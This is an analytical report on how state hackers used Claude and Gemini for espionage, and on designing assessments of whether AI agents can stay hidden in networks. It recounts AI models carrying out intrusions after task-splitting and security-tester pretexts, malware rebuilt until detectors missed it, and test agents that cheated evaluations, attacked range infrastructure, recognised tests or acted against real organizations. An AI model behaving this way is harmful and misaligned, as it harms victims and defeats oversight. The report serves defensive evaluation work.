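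People ran this campaign and used Claude as an adviser and programmer. Claude wrote scanning tools, improved the group's password guessing and cracking, set up chains of proxies to hide the group's traffic, and helped plan how to move through networks. It helped with 12 of the 14 tactics then in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. That count measures only breadth, since one question about a tactic counts as much as months of work on it.

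Anthropic's analysts found the group through "ad hoc threat hunting" rather than an automatic alarm. They linked it to China by its language, methods and targets, and judged that it was probably collecting intelligence. The nine months cover the group's whole campaign, whereas Volt Typhoon had been in a single network, the Littleton utility's, for about that long when the FBI called. Anthropic does not describe any attempt to reach OT.

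### The campaign that Claude mostly ran

A month later, Anthropic detected a campaign in which the AI carried out most of the operation itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful succeeded and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

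The operators built software that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security companies that were testing defenses. People chose the targets. They also had to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen logins to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic gives two examples of how the work was divided:

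| Task | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes to review the findings and approve the attack |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes to review the results and approve what to take |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. But Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, and the operators must also have spent time building their software and choosing targets, so their share of the whole operation was presumably larger than 10–20%.

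Once inside a network, Claude mapped its internal services, worked out which stolen logins gave access to which systems, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence agency. It also automatically kept detailed notes of the kind a years-long operation needs, so the operators could resume an attack after a break or pass it to colleagues. Anthropic found evidence that the operators handed lasting access to other teams once they had the intelligence they wanted. Those teams may have worked more quietly, but Anthropic does not describe what they did.

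The activity that Anthropic could observe was fast data collection. At its peak, Claude carried out several operations per second, which no human administrator could do. In the database example, Claude created a new account to get back in later. A defender can find such an account by comparing the list of accounts with the list of staff, but Volt Typhoon mostly uses accounts that already belong to someone. The operators relied on openly available penetration testing tools, so they needed little custom malware, but they weren't living off the land.

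Claude also made mistakes that would matter more in a quiet operation. It often overstated what it had found, and sometimes reported credentials that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, and each time they tried credentials that didn't work, they would leave a failed sign-in in the victim's log.

Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity and spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims. The company did not say whether any victim had already noticed the intrusion. It also published no internet addresses or file fingerprints with the report and did not explain why it attributed the campaign to the Chinese state, so outsiders have little to check.

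### Keeping access with AI

Two cases from 2026 come closer to the work that follows a break-in. Both appear in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

The first is a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reports that link the operators to Midnight Blizzard, also called APT29, a Russian group known for staying hidden in networks for long periods. Claude ran commands on victims' systems, collected logins and moved between machines, while a person chose each target.

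The operators also used AI to keep their access, by automating the registration of their own devices in victims' cloud accounts. Scheduled jobs automatically renewed stolen access tokens, which keep a user signed in. Volt Typhoon returned to collect new passwords for the same purpose. Because registering a device is an ordinary function of a cloud service, it is the clearest example in these cases of AI helping intruders live off the land. A defender could still identify the extra device by asking the account's owner about it.

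One of the operation's intrusions followed much the same route as Volt Typhoon's. At a government technology authority in North Africa, the operators stole logins for a VPN device, took over the central account server and copied the whole database of logins. They then took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies. A pre-positioned intruder would have had little reason to risk discovery by taking so much.

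The same operators relied heavily on malware. Their AI agents tested it against security products and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognized it. Anthropic argues that an attacker can now, at least in theory, get around new detections faster than defenders can develop them. That would weaken defenses that search for known files, but it would help Volt Typhoon little because the group leaves few such files.

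Anthropic says its threat intelligence team identified the operation but does not explain how. It notes that in July 2026 Microsoft had described one of the group's methods, which was to deliver malware to hotel guests through the hotel's Wi-Fi. Microsoft's description supports Anthropic's account of that method, though not necessarily its account of what the AI did.

The second case involves Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, who targeted about 50 organizations. Two of them were undergraduates, and one was applying for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic calls their work espionage and found that some of it matched the Chinese state's intelligence priorities, but does not name a state sponsor. The case is therefore weaker evidence about state operators than the Russian one.

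These operators had AI search network device software around the clock for flaws. One effort produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Their system saved target lists, stolen logins and standing instructions between sessions, so the AI could continue where it had stopped. Inside a network, the AI listed the machines, reused stolen logins and moved on to the next host. The operators took part directly in these intrusions and concentrated on victims in China.

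They therefore used AI to get in through edge devices and to retain knowledge over time, two skills that a Volt Typhoon operation requires. But they showed less restraint than Volt Typhoon, extracting hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education company, for example.

### Building relays and studying routers

Google has found Chinese groups using AI to prepare ways of hiding an intrusion. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the group APT27 using Google's Gemini model to speed up its work on a program for managing a fleet of devices. Google thinks the program was probably for a relay network. The program was set to pass traffic through three devices, while an ordinary VPN typically uses one, and it supported routers and mobile Wi-Fi devices.

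This is the closest match in these reports to Volt Typhoon's way of hiding its traffic. But Google saw a tool being developed, which does not show whether the group used it in an intrusion. People still had to obtain the devices. AI would save them programming time, but programming may be a small part of the work of running a relay network.

Another group, UNC2814, asked Gemini to look for flaws in TP-Link router software. It told the model to act as a security expert, a pretext meant to get around its safeguards. Google does not report that the group found a usable flaw this way.

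A third group, which Google suspects is linked to China, used AI agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents kept a running record of what each target exposed to the internet and used it to choose their next tool. They did this reconnaissance with little human supervision, and it would be equally useful for espionage and sabotage.

### Automation without stealth

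The most automated attack on record was also noisy. In the November 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google described what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system compared widely used software before and after each security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, wrote an attack and launched it. Other scripts explored victims' networks, guessed passwords and installed web shells, and one deleted web shells left by rival hackers.

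Google did not name a group or a state. It identified the hackers as Russian speakers from comments in their code, and data on one of their servers pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. According to Otto, such tools give up stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces, which makes them poorly suited to pre-positioning.

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes another fast operation that Google studied. Attackers used AI agents to break into a cloud system and then plan, build and run a mass theft of logins, all in less than six hours. Otto says a group linked to China is also building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage. That framework could turn out to be quieter, but so far the evidence shows only that it is being built.

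Across these cases, there is fairly strong evidence that AI has been used to handle logins and learn the layout of networks. There is much less evidence of AI using the built-in Windows programs that Volt Typhoon prefers, and none of AI choosing not to use a working login because it might look odd.

### Why the quiet cases may be missing

An AI developer can see how people misuse its own services. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. Google can see how people use Gemini and also learns from the break-ins that Mandiant investigates. Neither would have any record of a group that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers. The Russian-speaking hackers' system combined leading commercial models with locally hosted ones, so no single developer could have seen everything it did.

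Careful operators have good reason to avoid an American company's AI service, because getting help with a victim's network would mean describing that network to a company that might keep a record. Anthropic used its records of GTG-1002 to identify and warn victims. Using a single AI account against many victims would also undo much of Volt Typhoon's effort to keep its operations separate.

Even on a commercial service, the developer may not know who is using it. Google found Chinese groups using or trying out tools that create accounts automatically and combine many accounts behind a relay. Anthropic has seen criminals steal AI keys, the codes that give software access to a paid service, from their victims and use them. One gang used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. To the developer, such requests appear to come from the key's rightful owner. Anthropic compares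 this to living off the land, since the intruder uses something the victim already has.

Public reports could miss many of the state groups that use AI. Suppose ten groups use it, six through American services and four on their own computers. If developers catch half of the six, the public will hear about only those three. If the four are also the most careful, AI-assisted hacking will look easier to detect than it is.

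Investigators can sometimes find AI use without a developer's records. The code for one zero-day attack contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, and from these Google concluded that criminals had used an AI model, probably not Gemini, to write it. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discusses a report by the security company Bitdefender on a Chinese espionage group that is using AI to expand its collection of malware. Investigators had code to examine in both cases, but an operator who signs in with a stolen password and types a few ordinary commands leaves no such code, so the victim's log may look the same whether a person or a model chose the commands.

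The selection problem doesn't prove that quiet groups are using AI. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told ITPro that it is now safe to assume all hacking groups use AI in some way, but that assumption isn't evidence that any particular group does. The Russian operation also shows that even a group with a reputation for stealth may accept the risk of using an American service. Leading commercial models are better than open-weight ones, and some operators evidently think the difference justifies the risk.

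The developers also published only some of the cases they saw. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse. Anthropic and Google sell AI for defending networks, so they benefit when readers believe that attackers are using AI.

### Volt Typhoon itself

None of the cases above names Volt Typhoon, so they provide no direct evidence that the group has used AI. They are also poor evidence that it hasn't, because a group this careful would be among the hardest for AI developers to detect.

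Volt Typhoon's known behavior doesn't show whether it has used AI. CISA's 2024 account describes misspelled commands and visits to help pages, which suggest that people were doing the work by hand, but that work took place before AI agents could do much of it. Ordinary scripts could account for the automation behind the group's relay chains.

### AI agents that entered real systems

AI agents under test have also entered real outside systems without a hostile operator. Otto mentions that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026, apparently without aiming at specific targets. According to Gizmodo, the company behind the AI agents in one incident reportedly knew about it well before others did.

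A developer's discovery of an intrusion by its agent is weak evidence about how stealthy the agent was, because the developer can read the agent's records, while the victim has only its own logs. A more useful measure would be how long after the agent's entry the victim's staff noticed it without being told.

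## How could an AI assessment test for this kind of operation?

An assessor could have an AI agent try to break into a simulated utility and return dozens of times without being discovered. The test would need realistic background activity on the network, working detection, defenders who respond, and scoring that counts discovery as failure. None of the AI tests described above has all four.

The closest existing design is a competition for human attackers, described in *StealthCup* (Kern, Steffan and colleagues, 2025). Fifty-two participants in 12 teams, most of them from security companies, attacked copies of the same network. Each copy had 13 servers, including a Windows domain and a control system for a simulated water pump. Two commercial and two open-source products monitored for intruders, and each alert added penalty points according to its severity.

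Eight teams took over the office domain, but only one also reached the pump's controller without help and caused a simulated chemical spill. That team won the main prize even though it came last for stealth on the office network. It would probably have won nothing if discovery had counted as failure.

Kern and colleagues compared the teams' actions with the February 2024 advisory on Volt Typhoon. The teams had used all 28 of the group's listed techniques that were possible on this network. A test network can therefore elicit the right kinds of action, but the teams used them all in hours, so the comparison doesn't measure patience. The network also had no simulated staff whose habits the teams could imitate.

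### The network and its defenders

The simulated utility would need several hundred machines. Darktrace and ExtraHop, which make detection software, declined to join StealthCup because their products need about 500 machines to learn a useful baseline. The utility would also need simulated staff who sign in, make mistakes, go on holiday and replace servers at night. Assessors could model these habits on real records, such as a data set in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) that covers 58 days of sign-ins at a real organization, about 1.05 billion events. The simulated staff should behave irregularly, because an agent could easily tell identical scripted users from real ones.

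Detection software needs time to adjust to a network. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites Microsoft's advice to run new rules for 30 days without blocking anything, count the false alarms, and then add exceptions. It also cites a four-year study of security teams that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, came from real attacks. A simulated defender who sees only those few alerts has a far easier job than a real team that has to find them among all the others.

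The defenders should be able to lock accounts, disconnect machines and phone a simulated administrator to ask whether some activity was theirs. The defenders' skill can determine how far the attacker gets. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI attacker took control of 11 machines on an undefended network. One AI defender cut that to 6 and increased the time the attacker needed from about 4 hours to 12. Another defender failed to change the passwords, and the attacker still took control of 11 machines.

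An assessor should therefore test each agent against several levels of defense. *ZERO-APT* (2026) uses three levels, but its weakest defender reads logs full of normal activity, while the next level gets clean logs and detection rules. A difference in results between those two levels could come from the cleaner logs or the detection rules. A better test would keep the background activity the same and vary only the defenders' skill and tools.

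The test also needs a precise definition of discovery. A reasonable rule is that the defenders have discovered the agent once they conclude that an intruder is present and correctly name at least one account or machine it has used. An alert alone is not enough, because the defenders might not read it.

### Testing skills alone and together

The ten skills identified earlier need different components. An assessor can test about half of them separately, but can test the others meaningfully only on a working network.

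| Skill | Test component | Alone or together |
|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | A fictional utility's website and staff pages | Alone |
| Getting through an edge device | A firewall with a known flaw | Alone |
| Building and rotating relays | A closed network of simulated routers | Alone |
| Knowing what the logs record | Predicting the log entries an action will leave | Alone |
| Understanding OT | Engineering diagrams and a simulated pump | Alone |
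| Inferring what is normal | Sign-in records from two different networks | Alone first, then with stolen accounts |
| Using stolen accounts as their owners would | A working login, simulated staff and a defender | Together |
| Restraint | An opportunity that a careful intruder would leave alone | Together |
| Keeping knowledge over months | A fresh copy of the agent that has only its predecessor's notes | Together |
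| Keeping operations separate | Several victims whose defenders share what they find | Together |

Separate tests take few resources to run and show where an agent is weak. Irregular could see that GPT-6 Astra had barely improved at evasion only because it scored evasion separately. But good scores on separate tasks don't guarantee that an agent can carry out a whole operation well. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that models often do well on single tasks and then fail when they have to sequence them or recover from their own errors. An agent might describe an administrator's routine perfectly and still sign in at the wrong hour after a failed command changes its plans.

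### What to measure

The main measure is the share of runs in which the agent reaches its goal without the defenders discovering it. Both conditions are necessary, because an agent that never signs in would also go undetected. For pre-positioning, the goal is to maintain working access. The assessor could check this by telling the agent, at a moment it can't predict, to place a harmless marker on the simulated control system within a day.

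*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* defines time to detection as the time from an attack's first event to the first alert about it. This test should instead measure the time until the defenders reach the right conclusion. An average would leave out runs the defenders never discover, just as published dwell times leave out undiscovered intrusions, so the assessor should report the share of runs still hidden after, say, 10, 30 and 60 sessions.

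Alerts per session show how close the agent came to discovery. Three alerts would stand out among ten a day but probably not among 24,000, so the assessor should report false alarms too. Severity also matters. In StealthCup, the penalty for a critical alert from one open-source product was 1,000 times the penalty for a low-severity one, partly because that product raised low-severity alerts for ordinary sign-ins.

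The last measure is whether investigators can later reconstruct what happened. After each run, the assessor would give them the logs, tell them there had been an intrusion, and ask how the agent got in, which accounts and machines it used, and what it took. An agent that stays hidden for five simulated years but leaves a complete trail is less dangerous than one whose victim can't work out which accounts to close. StealthCup's organizers had to rely partly on the teams' own descriptions, which could leave steps out. With an AI agent, the assessor has a record of every command and can check the investigators' answers against it.

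### Ability and habit

An assessment can measure what an agent can do when told to stay hidden (its ability) and what it does when nobody mentions hiding (its habit). Ability is the better guide to misuse by a state, because a state operator would certainly tell the agent to stay hidden. Habit matters more for an agent that strays into a real network during ordinary work.

An assessor who combined runs where the agent is told to hide with runs where it isn't could miss both risks. Suppose an agent goes undetected in 80% of runs when told to hide and in 20% otherwise. The average of 50% describes neither situation. The gap of 60 percentage points shows that the agent can be careful when asked, though it usually isn't by default.

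StealthBench tested only how agents behave by habit. Dawson and Wood suspect that agents are careless because training rewards them for completing a task and rarely penalizes them for leaving traces. If so, an instruction or a little extra training might change the result considerably, and a poor score for habit would be weak evidence that an agent can't hide.

A fair test of ability has to give the agent suitable tools, clear instructions and enough computing time. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing time changes how capable agents appear. The scoring also has to match the instructions. StealthCup's organizers told teams to avoid detection, but they acknowledge that the prizes sometimes led teams to concentrate on winning objectives instead.

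### Human baselines

An agent's result of 40% undetected is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do. The agent is well behind skilled testers if they manage 90% on the same network against the same defenders, but ahead of them if they manage 35%. Rodriguez and colleagues also use experts' results to calibrate their tests.

Comparing an AI agent with novices is also useful. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent hacking puzzles from an earlier RAND study. In that study, people with 2025 chatbots and eight hours had almost never solved the harder ones. The agent solved each puzzle in under an hour, with little guidance and no expert help. Without the earlier results, the agent's success might have meant only that the puzzles were easy.

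StealthCup is not yet a suitable baseline for AI agents. Unlike a real intruder, its teams saw the alerts they triggered almost immediately and could start again with a clean score. Their scores improved quickly as they learned what to avoid. For a fair comparison, the human teams and the agent would get the same information and a single attempt.

The assessor should also include sessions by honest administrators. If the defenders wrongly flag 15% of these sessions and catch 18% of the agent's, they can hardly tell the two apart. Including honest sessions would also reveal a defender who caught every intruder by accusing everyone.

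### How many sessions would prove that an agent can stay hidden?

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real agent or network. Suppose an agent signs in once a month for five years, and each of the 60 sessions carries a 2% chance of detection. The chance that all 60 go unnoticed is 0.98<sup>60</sup>, or about 30%.

For an even chance of getting through all 60, the risk per session, p, has to satisfy

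(1 − p)<sup>60</sup> = 0.5

which gives p ≈ 1.15%.

Showing that an agent's risk is that low takes many trials. An agent with a 1.15% risk per session would get through *n* sessions unnoticed with a probability of 0.9885<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 5% at about 260 sessions. So if the defenders miss all 260 trial sessions, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1.15%. If they catch one, the assessor needs about 410 sessions in total to say the same.

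This standard is demanding. An agent with a true detection risk of 0.5% per session has a 74% chance of going undetected for 60 sessions, but a 27% chance of going undetected for 260. Most such agents would therefore fail to meet the standard, and the assessor shouldn't treat that failure as evidence that they are easy to catch.

Running 260 four-hour sessions would take 1,040 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra cost $11 an hour in AISI's range, so at that rate the agent's share of the cost would be about $11,000. Human defenders would cost far more, because each would have to work 1,040 hours, or half a working year.

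### Why the sessions are not independent

This calculation, like the earlier one for 20 visits, assumes that every session carries the same risk and that no session affects another. Suppose the defenders grow more watchful, and the risk is 1% in each of the first 30 sessions and 3% in each of the last 30. The chance of surviving all 60 is again about 30%, but an assessor who tested only the first 30 would predict 55%.

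Differences between networks have the opposite effect. If half of all victims never notice the agent and the other half have a 4% chance of noticing it in each session, the average risk is 2% per session, yet the agent would go undetected through all 60 sessions at 54% of victims. Trials on a single network can't show how much the risk varies between networks.

Prinos and Brush ran into this problem with Microsoft's Defender. Alerts left over from earlier runs made it treat the machines as high-risk, and it began locking accounts and isolating machines so quickly that several later runs produced almost no results. They had to clear the alerts after each experiment. Earlier runs can also help the attacker. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model save time by building on what a different model had already done to the target.

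In a test of long operations, the assessor should keep such leftovers between the sessions of one campaign, because a real victim would have them, and erase them before the next campaign. Counting whole campaigns then makes sense. An agent with an even chance of staying undetected through a 60-session campaign would do so five times in a row about 3% of the time. Five undetected campaigns would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that its chance is better than even. They take 300 sessions, only slightly more than 260, and require no assumption about how the sessions within a campaign affect one another. The five networks still have to be separate and reasonably typical of real victims.

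### Can a short test stand in for years?

The clock on a simulated network can jump forward a month between sessions, with software adding the sign-ins, updates and log deletions that would have happened in that time. Sixty four-hour sessions would then take ten days of continuous running.

During each jump, the network should change as a real one does. For example, an administrator might leave, the utility might replace its VPN, or a password might expire. Some of these changes could appear in emails or calendars that the agent could have read before the jump, and others should come without warning. A cautious agent would check whether its notes were still accurate before relying on them.

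Each session should start with a fresh copy of the agent that has only the notes from earlier sessions. This tests the handover that a state group would face when its staff changed. It also exposes mistakes that one continuous run would hide, such as failing to record that an account's owner had become suspicious.

Human defenders are harder to speed up. Over ten days they don't forget what they saw, change jobs or grow bored, and they know the assessor has hired them to look for an intruder. Including campaigns with no intruder would help, because the defenders could no longer assume there was one to find.

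Similarly, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* gives its detection software only 12 hours of activity to learn from, which doesn't cover one full day, let alone a weekend or a month-end backup. Reading years of logs is also expensive. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) leaves attacks with very long logs out of one of its tasks because having language models read them would cost both researchers and working defenders too much.

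Compressed tests can cover memory, changing networks and repeated exposure, but they reproduce years of human inattention poorly. An assessor could check them by running a few campaigns in real time for six months and comparing their discovery rate with that of the compressed tests. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* estimates that a multi-stage operation takes an expert weeks or months of work, so six months would cover many ordinary operations, but only a tenth of Volt Typhoon's longest known stays.

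### Could the test create the skill it measures?

A range that automatically scores stealth could also train an agent to be stealthy. The developer would only have to run the agent many times and reward the runs that the defenders missed. StealthCup's live alerts had a similar effect on people. Dawson and Wood released their benchmark publicly and list developing "stealth-aware agents" among its purposes, although they have professional security testing in mind.

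They reply that defenders can learn what to look for from the same mistakes. That is a good argument for testing, but testing doesn't require anyone to publish a ready-made training environment. An assessor can keep the network private, give the agent no feedback on alerts and forbid the developer to train on the results. A few hundred sessions under those conditions would teach a model little. The danger is greater if developers build the test networks themselves, because they would then control both the scoring and the training.

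### Are simulated defenders too weak?

Weak defenders would make every agent look stealthy, and even defenders who do well in rehearsal may miss an opponent who adapts. Before StealthCup, the organizers wrote detection rules for their own network and confirmed that the rules caught every planned attack. In the competition, however, 11 of the 32 techniques they analyzed set off no alert from any product.

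Sperisen and colleagues conclude that assessments now need active defenders, but warn that including them costs much more and makes the results depend on the defenders' skill. AISI plans to add defenders by simulating networks with real-time incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

If the defenders miss even a deliberately careless attacker, the assessor should report the result only as a test against weak defense. The result still has some value because many small utilities have weak defenses. The public could learn something from it about Littleton, but not about a large electricity company with its own security team.

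### Will agents recognize the test?

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave unusually well, hide its ability or take risks it would avoid in a real network. AISI placed an agent in a closed environment in April 2026 and found that it could name the institute and identify a human operator, despite measures to prevent this. Three months later, the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Agents in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* looked up published solutions, and some attacked the range's own infrastructure when defenders blocked them.

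In tests of ability, the assessor can tell the agent that it is being tested and ask it to do its best. The agent might still underperform on purpose or exploit flaws in the simulation, so someone has to read its records. An agent that recognizes the test is a bigger problem in tests of habit, because their results are useful only if the agent behaves as it would elsewhere. Comparing runs with more and fewer signs of a simulation would show whether those signs change the agent's behavior, but it could not prove that the agent believed the simulation was real.

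An agent told to hide from the defenders might also hide from the assessor, so the system that records its actions should sit outside the simulated network, where the agent can't reach it. The network also needs strong isolation from the internet, because agents in an AISI cyber test took unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

### Does stealth matter less than scale?

AI might change these operations mainly by letting a few people run many of them. Suppose a human team can maintain access to 10 utilities, with a 1% risk of detection per session. After 60 sessions at each utility, it would still be hidden in about 5. With AI agents, the same team might manage 200 utilities with a 2% risk per session and still be hidden in about 60, even though the agents are easier to catch.

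This is a strong objection to judging an agent by stealth alone, but about 140 victims would discover the agents in this example, and if the operations shared relays or habits, those discoveries could expose the remaining 60. The assessor can test for this by running campaigns against several simulated utilities at once and letting their defenders exchange warnings. The assessor should also report the hours of human work per campaign and how many campaigns one person can supervise before the failure rate rises. Rodriguez and colleagues also recommend measuring how well an AI system can repeat a task across many targets.

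### What to publish and what to withhold

The assessor should publish enough detail for readers to judge how hard the test was, including the size of the network, the strength of the defenders, the instructions to the agent, the number of campaigns and the results for people. It should report rates with their margins of error and the number of false alarms, and disclose any setup errors. AISI disclosed a setup error that gave the agents a head start in Zero Energy, so Thesis9 could warn its readers about it.

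The assessor should not publish the complete records of undetected runs, any list of actions that a particular product misses, or the automatic scoring system. It should share these privately with the makers of the detection products and the relevant government agencies so that they can fix the gaps. When GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in real software, Irregular similarly reported them to the parties responsible and described them publicly only in general terms.

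StealthCup's organizers were more open, releasing the network's design, the logs, the alerts and the teams' descriptions of their attacks. They left out the names of the commercial products, as the license terms required. Other researchers can use this material to check their work, and professional testers already knew the techniques. The case for secrecy is stronger when an AI agent has found new ways to stay hidden, because anyone with a similar model could copy them at once. If those methods are kept secret, a second assessor with full access could check the results on the public's behalf.
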